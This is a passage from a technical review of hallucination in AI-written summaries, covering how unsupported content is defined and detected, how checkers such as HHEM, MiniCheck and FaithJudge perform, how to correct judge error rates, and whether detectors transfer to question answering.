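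Copying is still an attractive remedy. *BLooP* (2026) presents a method that steers a language model towards word pairs from the source, and acknowledges that this trades some abstraction for faithfulness. It argues that the copying is selective because a slightly larger share of the remaining new words also appear in the human-written summaries (4.9%, up from 4.8%). But the method also halved the share of the human writers' new words that the model reproduced, from 4.0% to 2.0%. The paper calls the loss "modest", which understates it. Neither figure shows whether faithfulness improved more than it would have from the extra copying alone, the comparison that Ladhak and colleagues asked for.

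### Words the model would have written anyway

Coverage shows which words a summary shares with its source, but not why the model wrote them. "Khan" may follow "Sadiq" because the article mentions him, or because "Khan" is the most likely next word even without the article. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, tried to distinguish these cases by removing the article from the model's input.

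Xu and Durrett had BART summarise an article normally. At each step, they also had two other versions of the model predict the next word from the unfinished summary alone: BART before it had learned to summarise, and the trained summariser without the article. They compared predictions by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities for every possible next word, which gives 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. When both versions without the article came within 0.5 of the summariser with the article, Xu and Durrett classed the choice of word as one that a plain language model would make. When both were further away, they classed it as dependent on the article.

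On XSum, the model could predict 17.6% of words without the article and needed the article for 69.6%. About half of the words in the first group were prepositions and words such as "the", which would not count as hallucinations, but the group also included "Obama" after "Barack". Only the version trained on XSum could predict a further 2.1% without the article, which suggests it had memorised habits of the training summaries. For example, 0.5% of those summaries open with the stock phrase "letters from African journalists".

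If a model has already seen an article in training, its summary may be correct even if it didn't rely on the copy it was given. On CNN/DailyMail, BART without any summarisation training gave a probability of 0.99 to "match" in a sentence naming the footballer Danny Welbeck man of the match. Xu and Durrett suspected that the model had seen some test articles before. They searched a public collection of web text of the kind used to train such models and found matches for 4.5% of the dataset's test examples.

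The experiment measures whether the model needed the article to predict a word, not whether the article supports that word. "Khan" needed no article, but it is supported because the article mentions a Mr Khan. In a summary of a story about the 2016 London mayoral race, "Cameron" had a probability of 0.01 without the article and 0.99 with it, but the single word "minister" was enough to raise it to 0.90. The article prompted the name, but the model had learned in training who was prime minister. In another summary, the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin announces her retirement after the Rio Olympics, whereas the article says that her horse will retire. BART had to combine two sentences from the article to produce that error, so the false claim depended on the source.

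Xu and Durrett also acknowledge that a version of the model without the article can produce the same word in a different way, so a match does not prove that the full model ignored the text. Lee and colleagues replaced personal details in 25 booking conversations with placeholders. All six models became less faithful, BART by 3.8 points and GPT-4 Turbo by 2.0. They attribute this to models filling the gaps with details that were absent or wrong. The sample is small, but companies do redact call transcripts this way before summarising them.

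### True additions

Researchers disagree about how to score additions that are true. Maynez and colleagues tolerate them, arguing that writers naturally draw on background knowledge and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. George and Stuhlmüller count all such additions as errors.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, label true additions separately, as the annotators of FaithBench later did with their "benign" label. One of their examples is an article on asylum policy that refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps a reader who has never heard of him. They went through 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and labelled all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items:

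| Label | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| In the article, but misrepresented | 1.9% |

The same summaries have an error rate of 32.3% under a strict rule that counts true additions as errors, and 16.8% under a rule that accepts them.

Cao and colleagues found that about half of the additions in BART's summaries were true, while Maynez and colleagues had found fewer than one in ten. BART was a stronger model than the one used in the earlier study, but the two studies also counted differently. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted a whole sentence as false if it contained a single false detail.

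Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which additions were true by comparing the probability of each name with and without the article, an idea close to Xu and Durrett's. Their classifier judged truth correctly for 91.0% of items, against 81.3% for a simple test of whether the words occur in the article. At judging whether the article supported an item, the simple test did almost as well as the classifier (92.9% against 93.1%). But the experiment left out misrepresented items, in which a name can occur in the article and still be wrong, so this result may overstate how well copying indicates faithfulness.

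The strict rule suits summaries that a reader must be able to trace to a particular document, such as a contract, a patient's record or the internal files behind a company's RAG system. Even a true addition is a problem there, because the reader will assume it came from the document. The rule also suits large comparisons of models, since a checker needs only the source. Accepting true additions makes more sense for a news digest or an explanation for newcomers, where readers may need to be told who "Mr Juncker" is. But checking whether additions are true requires the open-ended search for evidence that testing on summaries was meant to avoid. Labelling true and false additions separately requires the same search, but it lets readers calculate the error rate under either rule, which makes it the best choice for research on why models add things.

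## How summaries are checked against their sources, and how often the checks err

Evaluators must apply their rule for unsupported content to hundreds or thousands of summaries, too many to check by hand. Most published hallucination rates therefore come from automatic checkers, and the checkers' mistakes affect those rates.

### From a summary to a verdict

In a full check, the checker splits the summary into claims, finds the source passage relevant to each one, judges whether the passage supports the claim, and combines the verdicts. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The source text reports that Philips drew the attention of the authorities after selling more than 250,000 units on Amazon. The police investigated for a month and concluded that Philips could continue without restrictions.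 In the summary, Amazon is the company under investigation, its sales are a record, and the police order it to cease operations.

| Claim in the summary | Relevant passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales reached a record | More than 250,000 units sold; no mention of a record | No |
| Amazon was under investigation | Philips drew the authorities' attention | No |
| The investigation lasted a month | The police investigated for a month | Yes |
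| The police ordered Amazon to cease operations | The police let Philips continue | No |

Evaluators can combine these verdicts in several ways. A strict evaluator calls the whole summary hallucinated if any claim fails, while another might report the fraction of claims that are unsupported, such as three in four. George and Stuhlmüller have a language model estimate the probability that each claim is correct, then multiply the probabilities, making the simplifying assumption that the claims are independent. Eight claims at 0.95 each give 0.66, so a long summary can get a low score even when each claim is rated very likely to be correct.

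Many checkers skip the first two steps and compare the whole summary with the whole source. Splitting seems to help weaker judges most. On summaries with planted errors, George and Stuhlmüller found that ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt. GPT-4 was right 76.2% of the time with splitting and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

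### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Source text and a sentence from the summary | Probability that the source implies the sentence |
| Question-answering check | Source text and questions generated from the summary | How often source and summary give the same answer |
| Small trained detector | Source text with a summary or a single sentence | A score for how well the source supports it |
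| Prompted language model | Source text, summary and written instructions | A verdict, often with reasons or the offending words |

An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another. Researchers use it to check whether a source implies its summary. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts that the standard training data for these models transferred poorly to summaries. One difficulty is that the models are trained on short texts, whereas a source may be a long article. A system called SummaC therefore compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the document and aggregates the scores. This can fail when a claim combines information from two sentences of the document, such as the claim that the police investigated Philips after it had sold more than 250,000 units.

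A question-answering check turns the summary into questions, answers them from both the summary and the source, and looks for mismatches. For example, "Who was investigated?" gets the answer "Amazon" from the summary but "Philips" from the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that an error in the summary can also carry over into the question. "When did the police order Amazon to close?" presupposes an order that isn't in the source.

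HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is the small detector behind Vectara's leaderboard. It scores a summary against its source from 0 to 1, and the leaderboard counts the summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. Tamber and colleagues report that the open version 2.1 has 110 million parameters. Its training data included RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and answers with human labels, but Vectara keeps the other details confidential. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) report in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* that HHEM takes about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to process an input of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

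A single score for a whole summary can hide an error in one part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran HHEM on clean summaries and on summaries with planted hallucinations. It passed 79.4% of the clean summaries but caught only 32.2% of the hallucinated ones. They attribute the misses to the correct sentences, which make up most of a summary and keep its score high. When they instead scored each segment separately and flagged a summary if any segment failed, HHEM caught 54.4% of the hallucinated summaries but passed only 69.0% of the clean ones.

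MiniCheck takes a document and a single sentence and judges whether the document supports the sentence. Human-labelled errors are scarce, so its developers had GPT-4 write hallucinated examples for training. The versions Tamber and colleagues tested have between 355 million and 7 billion parameters.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to look for unsupported content. It needs no special training, but it is expensive to run. In a cost comparison in *FaithLens* (2025), GPT-5.2 cost $15.30 and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter detector cost $0.10. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models to list every error in a summary and found two typical faults. The models flagged details that the summary had left out, although the instructions told them to check only what it contained. They also accepted statements that were true but missing from the source, apparently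 because the statements matched what the models had learned in training. A judge that accepts such statements will miss additions like the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary.

The best of the four models scored 0.67 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors that the checker flags). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

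### Rates per claim and rates per summary

A hallucination rate means little without its unit. If a share *r* of claims is unsupported, errors are independent, and each summary has *n* claims, then:

*share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 11% of claims are unsupported, each summary has eight claims, and errors are independent, then about 61% of summaries (1 − 0.89⁸) contain at least one unsupported claim. Two competing companies could therefore truthfully report rates of 11% and 61% for the same summaries. Conversely, a rate of 10% per summary corresponds to about 1.3% per claim.

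The share of summaries that contain an error depends on how errors are distributed, as well as on the error rate per claim. If 11% of claims are unsupported, a hundred summaries of eight claims each contain 88 unsupported claims, which could fall in as few as 11 summaries or as many as 88. Real errors seem to cluster. George and Stuhlmüller's checker found an average of 1.26 hallucinations per GPT-4 summary. If errors were independent, over 70% of summaries would contain at least one, but the reported share was 63%.

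The checker's own mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, it will flag about 15% of faultless summaries with eight claims and a third of those with twenty. Splitting a summary into more claims therefore gives the checker more chances to find real errors, but also makes it more likely to flag a faultless summary.

Rates per claim also depend on how the checker splits the text, because the number of claims is the denominator. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, conclude that scores from different splitting rules are not interchangeable. The table above splits the sentence about Amazon into four claims, three of which fail. Peisakhovsky and colleagues turn the same sentence into six question-and-answer pairs, four of which fail.

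Some evaluators mark the offending words instead, but people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the Philips example, an annotator could reasonably mark "record" or the whole phrase "record number of sales". Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on 154 answers to questions by scoring each human annotator's marks, as if they were a detector's, against the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.29 when only identical boundaries counted and 0.65 when overlapping characters counted. A detector with a low word-level score may therefore be closer to human performance than it appears.

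### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* to collect hallucinations that are hard for automatic checkers to detect. They started with the articles on Vectara's leaderboard, some of which had been designed to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two people in the same profession. They ran five detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, on summaries of these articles by ten language models. An article qualified if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. The final version has 75 articles and 750 summaries.

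Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked the suspect words and labelled each span unwanted, benign or questionable. Questionable meant that readers could disagree on whether the span was a hallucination. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, and 0.58 when they also had to separate the questionable cases. They reached these figures after discussing their differences, and when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

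Bao and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags) and specificity (the share of clean summaries that it passes). Random guessing gives 50%. On the first version of FaithBench, the best of twelve detectors reached 58%.

Tamber and colleagues later compared a wider range of checkers on four datasets. AggreFact contains summaries by older models such as BART. RAGTruth and FaithBench contain summaries by newer models, and TofuEval covers meeting transcripts. The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the checkers, in per cent.

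| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| MiniCheck (7B), whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM 2.1, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| HHEM 2.1, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |

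No existing method averaged more than 78%, and the best result on FaithBench was 68.8%. Tamber and colleagues left out the 151 FaithBench summaries whose worst label was benign or questionable, so the FaithBench result covers only the clearer cases.

Their method, FaithJudge, shows a language model the other nine summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before it judges the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, these examples raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (a sensitivity of 0.813) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (a specificity of 0.867). When benign and questionable summaries also counted as hallucinated, balanced accuracy was 77.6% with the examples and 65.2% without them.

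Models that summarise the same article probably make errors on the same passages, so the examples show the judge where errors are likely. The method is useful for testing new models on a fixed set of articles. To use it to check summaries of its own documents, a company would first have to pay people to annotate several summaries of each document.

### Why FaithBench makes checkers look worse than they are

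If three of five detectors flag a summary and two pass it, either the three or the two are right, so the five average 60% or 40% accuracy on that summary. On a benchmark made up mostly of such splits, the detectors used to select it will average close to 50%, however good they are on ordinary text. HHEM and GPT-4o helped to select FaithBench's articles, and Tamber and colleagues warn that this may lower their scores. In the table, GPT-4o scores 62.5% on FaithBench and between 80% and 85% on the other three datasets.

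The effect should be weaker for o3-mini, which played no part in the selection, but it was still tested only on articles that were hard for other checkers. Bao and colleagues caution that their results hold only for challenging samples. More than half of the 750 summaries contain an unwanted hallucination, and the same caution applies to that rate.

FaithBench left out articles on which the detectors agreed, but they may sometimes have agreed on the wrong verdict, so checkers aren't necessarily reliable on those articles. Accuracy is probably higher on ordinary summaries than on FaithBench, but FaithBench can't show by how much.

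### Results from 2026

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) compared seven detection methods on the same tests, including FaithBench. GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason before answering, did best on FaithBench, with an F1 of 0.49 for finding sentences that contain a hallucination and 0.39 for finding the exact words. MiniCheck scored 0.38 on sentences. FaithJudge's 84.0% is not comparable with these figures because it is a balanced accuracy for whole summaries, from a judge given annotated examples. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so stronger models may well do better.

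Specialised training helped mainly on data like the training set. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 for finding the exact unsupported words in RAGTruth's test summaries, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5-mini, but it scored only 0.32 on FaithBench.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the human labels. Across all of SHAM-Bench's tasks, GPT-5-mini missed about a quarter of the human-marked passages entirely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. No person checked that classification, and a model may be biased towards agreeing with another model, so the true share could be much lower.

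In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries. Two of the researchers then re-examined cases where a model disagreed with the original label. On the smaller collection, with 235 summaries, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% under the old labels to 96.2% under the new ones, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. On the larger collection, both models came to about 91%, a figure based partly on extrapolation.

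The 96.2% is among the highest figures for any checker, but the procedure favoured the models. The two researchers saw each model's verdict and reasons before deciding. If they couldn't agree, a vote settled the label, and each model had one of the five votes. They also re-examined only disagreements, so any error that both models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data.

Still, other work supports the view that human annotators miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent, using a language model to suggest possible errors and people to confirm them. *FaithLens* cites an audit of two widely used benchmarks that found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Even careful annotators don't agree completely. Atasoy and colleagues' two researchers initially agreed on 88% of disputed cases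 in one collection and 83% in the other, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues' annotators agreed on 88% of a sample of 150. Flaws in the labels could account for differences of only a few points between the best checkers.

### Novels as sources

Most of these tests use news articles of a few hundred words. *LongNovel* (2026) tests checkers on summaries of Chinese and English fiction, with sources of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 test summaries contain hallucinations. Models made some of these errors naturally and introduced others on purpose into human-written summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

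| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on *LongNovel* | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

*LongNovel* reports that accuracy generally falls as the source gets longer, but the best model's accuracy doesn't. That model scores 83% at the greatest length, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 90% because there are only 100 summaries at that length. Scores below 50% are possible because an unusable reply counts as an error. MiniCheck's collapse in accuracy shows that a small detector built for short documents can't simply be applied to a book, although Qwen3-8B did well after training on suitable examples.

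A summary of a novel is hard to check partly because the evidence is scattered through the book. The summary may say that two characters became estranged when the book contains only a series of quarrels and silences, and the checker has to recognise that these amount to an estrangement. *LongNovel* found that models often failed at this kind of generalisation and also mistook rewording or harmless omissions for errors.

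One possible remedy is to split the summary into pieces and retrieve the relevant part of the book for each. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 83% but lowered that of DeepSeek-V3, an older model, from 68% to 51%. A summary passed only if every piece passed, so the weaker model's many small errors added up.

Human agreement on whether a summary contained hallucinations was high on *LongNovel*, at 0.90. However, the annotators saw a hallucinated summary next to a clean one, which makes the error easier to spot than for a checker that sees only one summary.

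### How judge errors distort a hallucination rate

Let *p* be the true share of hallucinated summaries. A judge flags some of these correctly and also flags some clean summaries by mistake, so the rate it reports is:

*observed rate* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The table applies this formula to FaithJudge's results on FaithBench, a sensitivity of 0.813 and a specificity of 0.867.

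| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 12.6% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| 60% | 48.8% | 5.3% | 54.1% |

The judge would flag 13.3% of the summaries from a model that never hallucinates. A model that hallucinates in 10% of its summaries has an observed rate only a fifth higher than one that hallucinates in 5%. When the true rate is below about 42%, the judge overstates it because false alarms outnumber missed hallucinations. Above that, the judge understates it.

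Solving the formula for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 20.1% becomes (0.201 + 0.867 − 1) ÷ 0.680, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. An evaluator has people label a calibration set, estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with their labels, and puts the estimates into the formula.

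The correction works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the test summaries as on the calibration set, though Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the share of hallucinated summaries can differ. FaithBench's figures do not meet this condition on easier articles. When Tamber and colleagues applied FaithJudge to RAGTruth, it flagged fewer than 20 of 150 summaries for ten of the twelve models they list. A specificity of 0.867 would produce about 20 false alarms in 150 clean summaries. For the model with the fewest flags, 10 in 150, the correction would give a hallucination rate of about minus 10%. FaithJudge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on RAGTruth than on FaithBench, which is further evidence that FaithBench's figures are pessimistic.

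The judge's error rates must also be the same for every model in a comparison. A judge might, for example, raise more false alarms about a model that paraphrases heavily than about one that copies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on two models' answers to exam questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. Using the same calibration for both models could produce a confident estimate that favoured the worse one. Dividing by a small number also magnifies every other error, so correcting a poor judge's results may be worse than leaving them uncorrected.

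Calibration needs many human labels. With the 599 labelled summaries behind FaithJudge's figures, the method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a margin of about 6.5 percentage points either side of a corrected rate of 5%, even if the judge then scores an unlimited number of new summaries. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity from only 203 clean summaries.

Sensitivity must also be measured on the same unit as the rate it corrects, so a sensitivity measured on single claims can't be used to correct a rate per summary. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, measured sensitivity on patterns of failure but needed it for single turns of a conversation, so it presents its corrected rates only as illustrations. It also describes how correction fails when an insensitive judge reports no failures, because the formula then returns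 zero or less, however many failures the judge missed.

George and Stuhlmüller used a simpler correction, cutting every model's reported rate by a third because about a third of the "unsupported" verdicts they checked by hand were wrong. This lowered the figure for GPT-4's own summaries from 1.26 hallucinations each to 0.84. But the share of "unsupported" verdicts that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are. With FaithJudge's error rates, it would be 24% at a true hallucination rate of 5% and 40% at a true rate of 10%. Applying one factor to every model therefore cuts the rate too much for the models that hallucinate most and too little for those that hallucinate least.

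These corrections all rely on the human labels being correct. If annotators miss real errors, some of the judge's apparent false alarms are correct, so its specificity is higher than measured and the corrected rate is too low.

### What "easier to detect" means in practice

A good judge that can read the source catches most hallucinations, even on difficult articles. FaithJudge flagged 81% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations in FaithBench, while the medical fact-checking system that had to retrieve its own evidence caught at most 56% of errors. The tasks and units differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction matches Vectara's prediction.

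A source also makes it possible to measure the checker's accuracy. Two people labelling a summary can settle many of their disagreements by pointing to a sentence in the article, so a few hundred labels are enough to roughly estimate the checker's sensitivity and specificity. When an open-ended answer contains an invented claim, there may be no such sentence to point to, so the checker's mistakes are harder to count.

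Neither advantage makes a single verdict trustworthy when hallucinations are rare. If 5% of summaries contained hallucinations, three out of four summaries flagged by a judge with FaithJudge's error rates would contain none. A company could still use this judge to choose which summaries a person should read, or to distinguish a model that hallucinates in 30% of its summaries from one that does so in 10%. Distinguishing 2% from 4% would require a judge with a much lower false-alarm rate on the same kind of document than FaithJudge has on FaithBench, and enough human labels to confirm that rate.

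## Whether detectors built on summaries work on other tasks

Human labels are expensive, so a company that wants to check a RAG system's answers has good reason to reuse an existing detector trained on summaries. This works only if the signs of unsupported content in summaries also appear in answers. Whether they do is a separate question from whether models that write faithful summaries also write faithful answers.

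Most studies of transfer report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not depend on where the evaluator sets the threshold for flagging an output, so it can stay high on a new task even if the old threshold no longer works.

### Attention to the source

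Some signals of hallucination exist only when the model has a source, such as how much weight it puts on that source as it writes. To choose each new token, a language model weighs all the tokens before it, both in the prompt and in its own output. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel, and the weights in each head add up to 1.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from these weights. If the prompt with the source has *N* tokens and the model has written *m* tokens so far, then for each head:

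*a(source)* = total attention to the source ÷ *N*

*a(new)* = total attention to the new text ÷ *m*

*lookback ratio* = *a(source)* ÷ (*a(source)* + *a(new)*)

Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on a 1,000-token article and 20% on the 20 tokens written so far. That is 0.0008 per article token and 0.01 per new token, so the ratio is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.01), or about 0.07. Dividing by length means a head with evenly spread attention has a ratio of 0.5, however long the article is.

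Llama 2 7B, the main model in the study, has 1,024 attention heads. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and fed the averages to a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each head and converts the weighted sum into a probability. More attention to the source went with supported text for some heads and with hallucination for others. The classifier did worse when it could use only one of these groups, so too little attention to the source doesn't fully explain hallucination in this model.

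The training data came from 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the task it was trained on and on the other task.

| Tested on | Text to be judged | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Marked passages | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Answers | Marked passages | 0.912 | 0.820 |
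| Summaries | Eight-token windows | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Answers | Eight-token windows | 0.871 | 0.660 |

The detector appears to transfer well on marked passages, but GPT-4o had already cut that text into pieces that were either wholly hallucinated or wholly clean, which nobody does for a deployed system. The windows are closer to real use, and on them the detector's score fell by about 0.2 in both directions of transfer.

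The other detectors in the comparison did no better than Lookback Lens on windows. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states (the numbers that represent the text inside the model) beat Lookback Lens in one case, scoring 0.847 on marked passages when it was trained on summaries and tested on answers, but it scored below 0.6 on windows. A text-based detector from Vectara, trained on about 731,000 summarisation examples, scored 0.766 on marked passages from summaries but 0.586 on marked passages from answers.

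These results are for models from 2023. *AggTruth* (2025) still ranked Lookback Lens as the best method for detecting hallucinations while a model writes, but objected that it counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, so changing the prompt could make it less reliable. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested a version limited to ten heads on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. When the heads were chosen on one of the six sources in the HaluBench benchmark, AUROC on the other five was 0.15 lower on average, at 0.51. The ten-head limit probably explains part of this drop, since Chuang and colleagues had also found that ten heads transferred worse than the full set. Two detectors that combine attention with the model's uncertainty, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, lost at most 0.01 in AUROC.

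### What happens when the source is removed

Xu and Durrett's comparison of BART's predictions with and without the article can also serve as a detector. If a sentence rests on the source, its words should become less likely when the source is gone, whereas a sentence the model would have written anyway should change little. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured this as:

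*gap* = average over the sentence's tokens of [ln *p*(token with the source) − ln *p*(token without it)]

In Xu and Durrett's example, the word "Cameron" has a probability of 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it, so it would contribute ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01), or 4.6. A word that is equally likely with or without the article contributes nothing. The detector flags the text when the gap is small. It needs no training, and any open model can compute the probabilities, so it also works on text from a closed model.

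Earlier researchers had used such gaps to score whole summaries and answers. Bouke found that scoring each sentence separately raised AUROC for unsupported sentences by 0.03 to 0.07 on the RAGTruth, TofuEval and RAGBench benchmarks. Besides summaries and answers, RAGTruth contains descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The RAGBench sample contains short answers, mostly to biomedical questions.

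| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with further features and a small classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The trained checkers and the judge did better on every benchmark, though not all of the differences are statistically clear. The gap's main advantage is that it can require little computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation. The version that scored 0.773 used a 14-billion-parameter model and required almost as much computation as the judge, and far more than MiniCheck.

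Only the first row tests transfer, because Bouke refitted the small classifier on each benchmark. The untrained gap fell from 0.745 to 0.603 on short answers. Bouke attributes this to a model having often learned such answers already, so even a well-supported answer stays likely when the passage is removed. This can't fully explain the drop, because MiniCheck doesn't compare results with and without the passage, and its score fell even further. About a quarter of the RAGBench cases were also too long and had to be cut. The refitted classifier scored 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions, slightly above its 0.775 on summaries, so question answering itself is not the obstacle.

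### Detectors that use internal representations

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC figures below are for Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
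|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network on hidden states | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP, which weighs use of the source against use of memory | 0.732 | 0.516 |

A linear classifier trained on SQuAD reached 0.686, so the dataset was not impossibly hard. ReDeEP is a less clear case because it also scored 0.516 in the study's ordinary SQuAD results, so it may just work badly on that dataset.

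Dubanowska and colleagues argue that the RAGTruth scores were inflated. In the test set, 123 of Llama 2 7B's 150 business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of its 150 answers and 51 of its 150 summaries. A classifier that ignores the text and flags every description would therefore catch 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and pass 197 of the 224 clean ones (88%). For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, AUROC is the average of these two rates, which is 0.712. SAPLMA's published score on the same data was 0.704, and ReDeEP's was 0.733.

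The descriptions are also easy to recognise, because their prompts contain data in the JSON format. A linear classifier on the model's hidden states identified these prompts perfectly. A detector trained on all three tasks can therefore score well by responding to JSON, which doesn't help on SQuAD. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions. A linear classifier trained only on summaries scored 0.60 on summaries and 0.53 on answers, and one trained only on answers scored 0.57 on answers and 0.53 on summaries. Neither did much better on its own task than on the other, so they had learned little that could transfer.

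The design of the classifiers may be partly to blame. Dubanowska and colleagues used only the last token's hidden state. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, averaged the hidden states over the whole response, which beat every single-token position they tried by at least 0.07. They also restricted the classifier to stop it memorising its training examples. Their detector takes its hidden states from a separate model that reads the source, question and finished response, so it does not matter which model wrote the response.

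The detector was trained on RAGTruth and tested on another collection, HaluEval. It scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on HaluEval's answers, depending on the model that supplied the hidden states, far above the chance-level results of 2025. On HaluEval's summaries it scored only 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 on RAGTruth's own. Its score fell more between the two sets of summaries than between the two sets of answers, so a detector trained on one task may still do worse on the same task in another collection.

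A detector could score highly on HaluEval's answers without checking whether the source supports them. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on HaluEval and then removed the source from the test inputs. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on answers, so HaluEval's hallucinated answers are apparently recognisable without the source.

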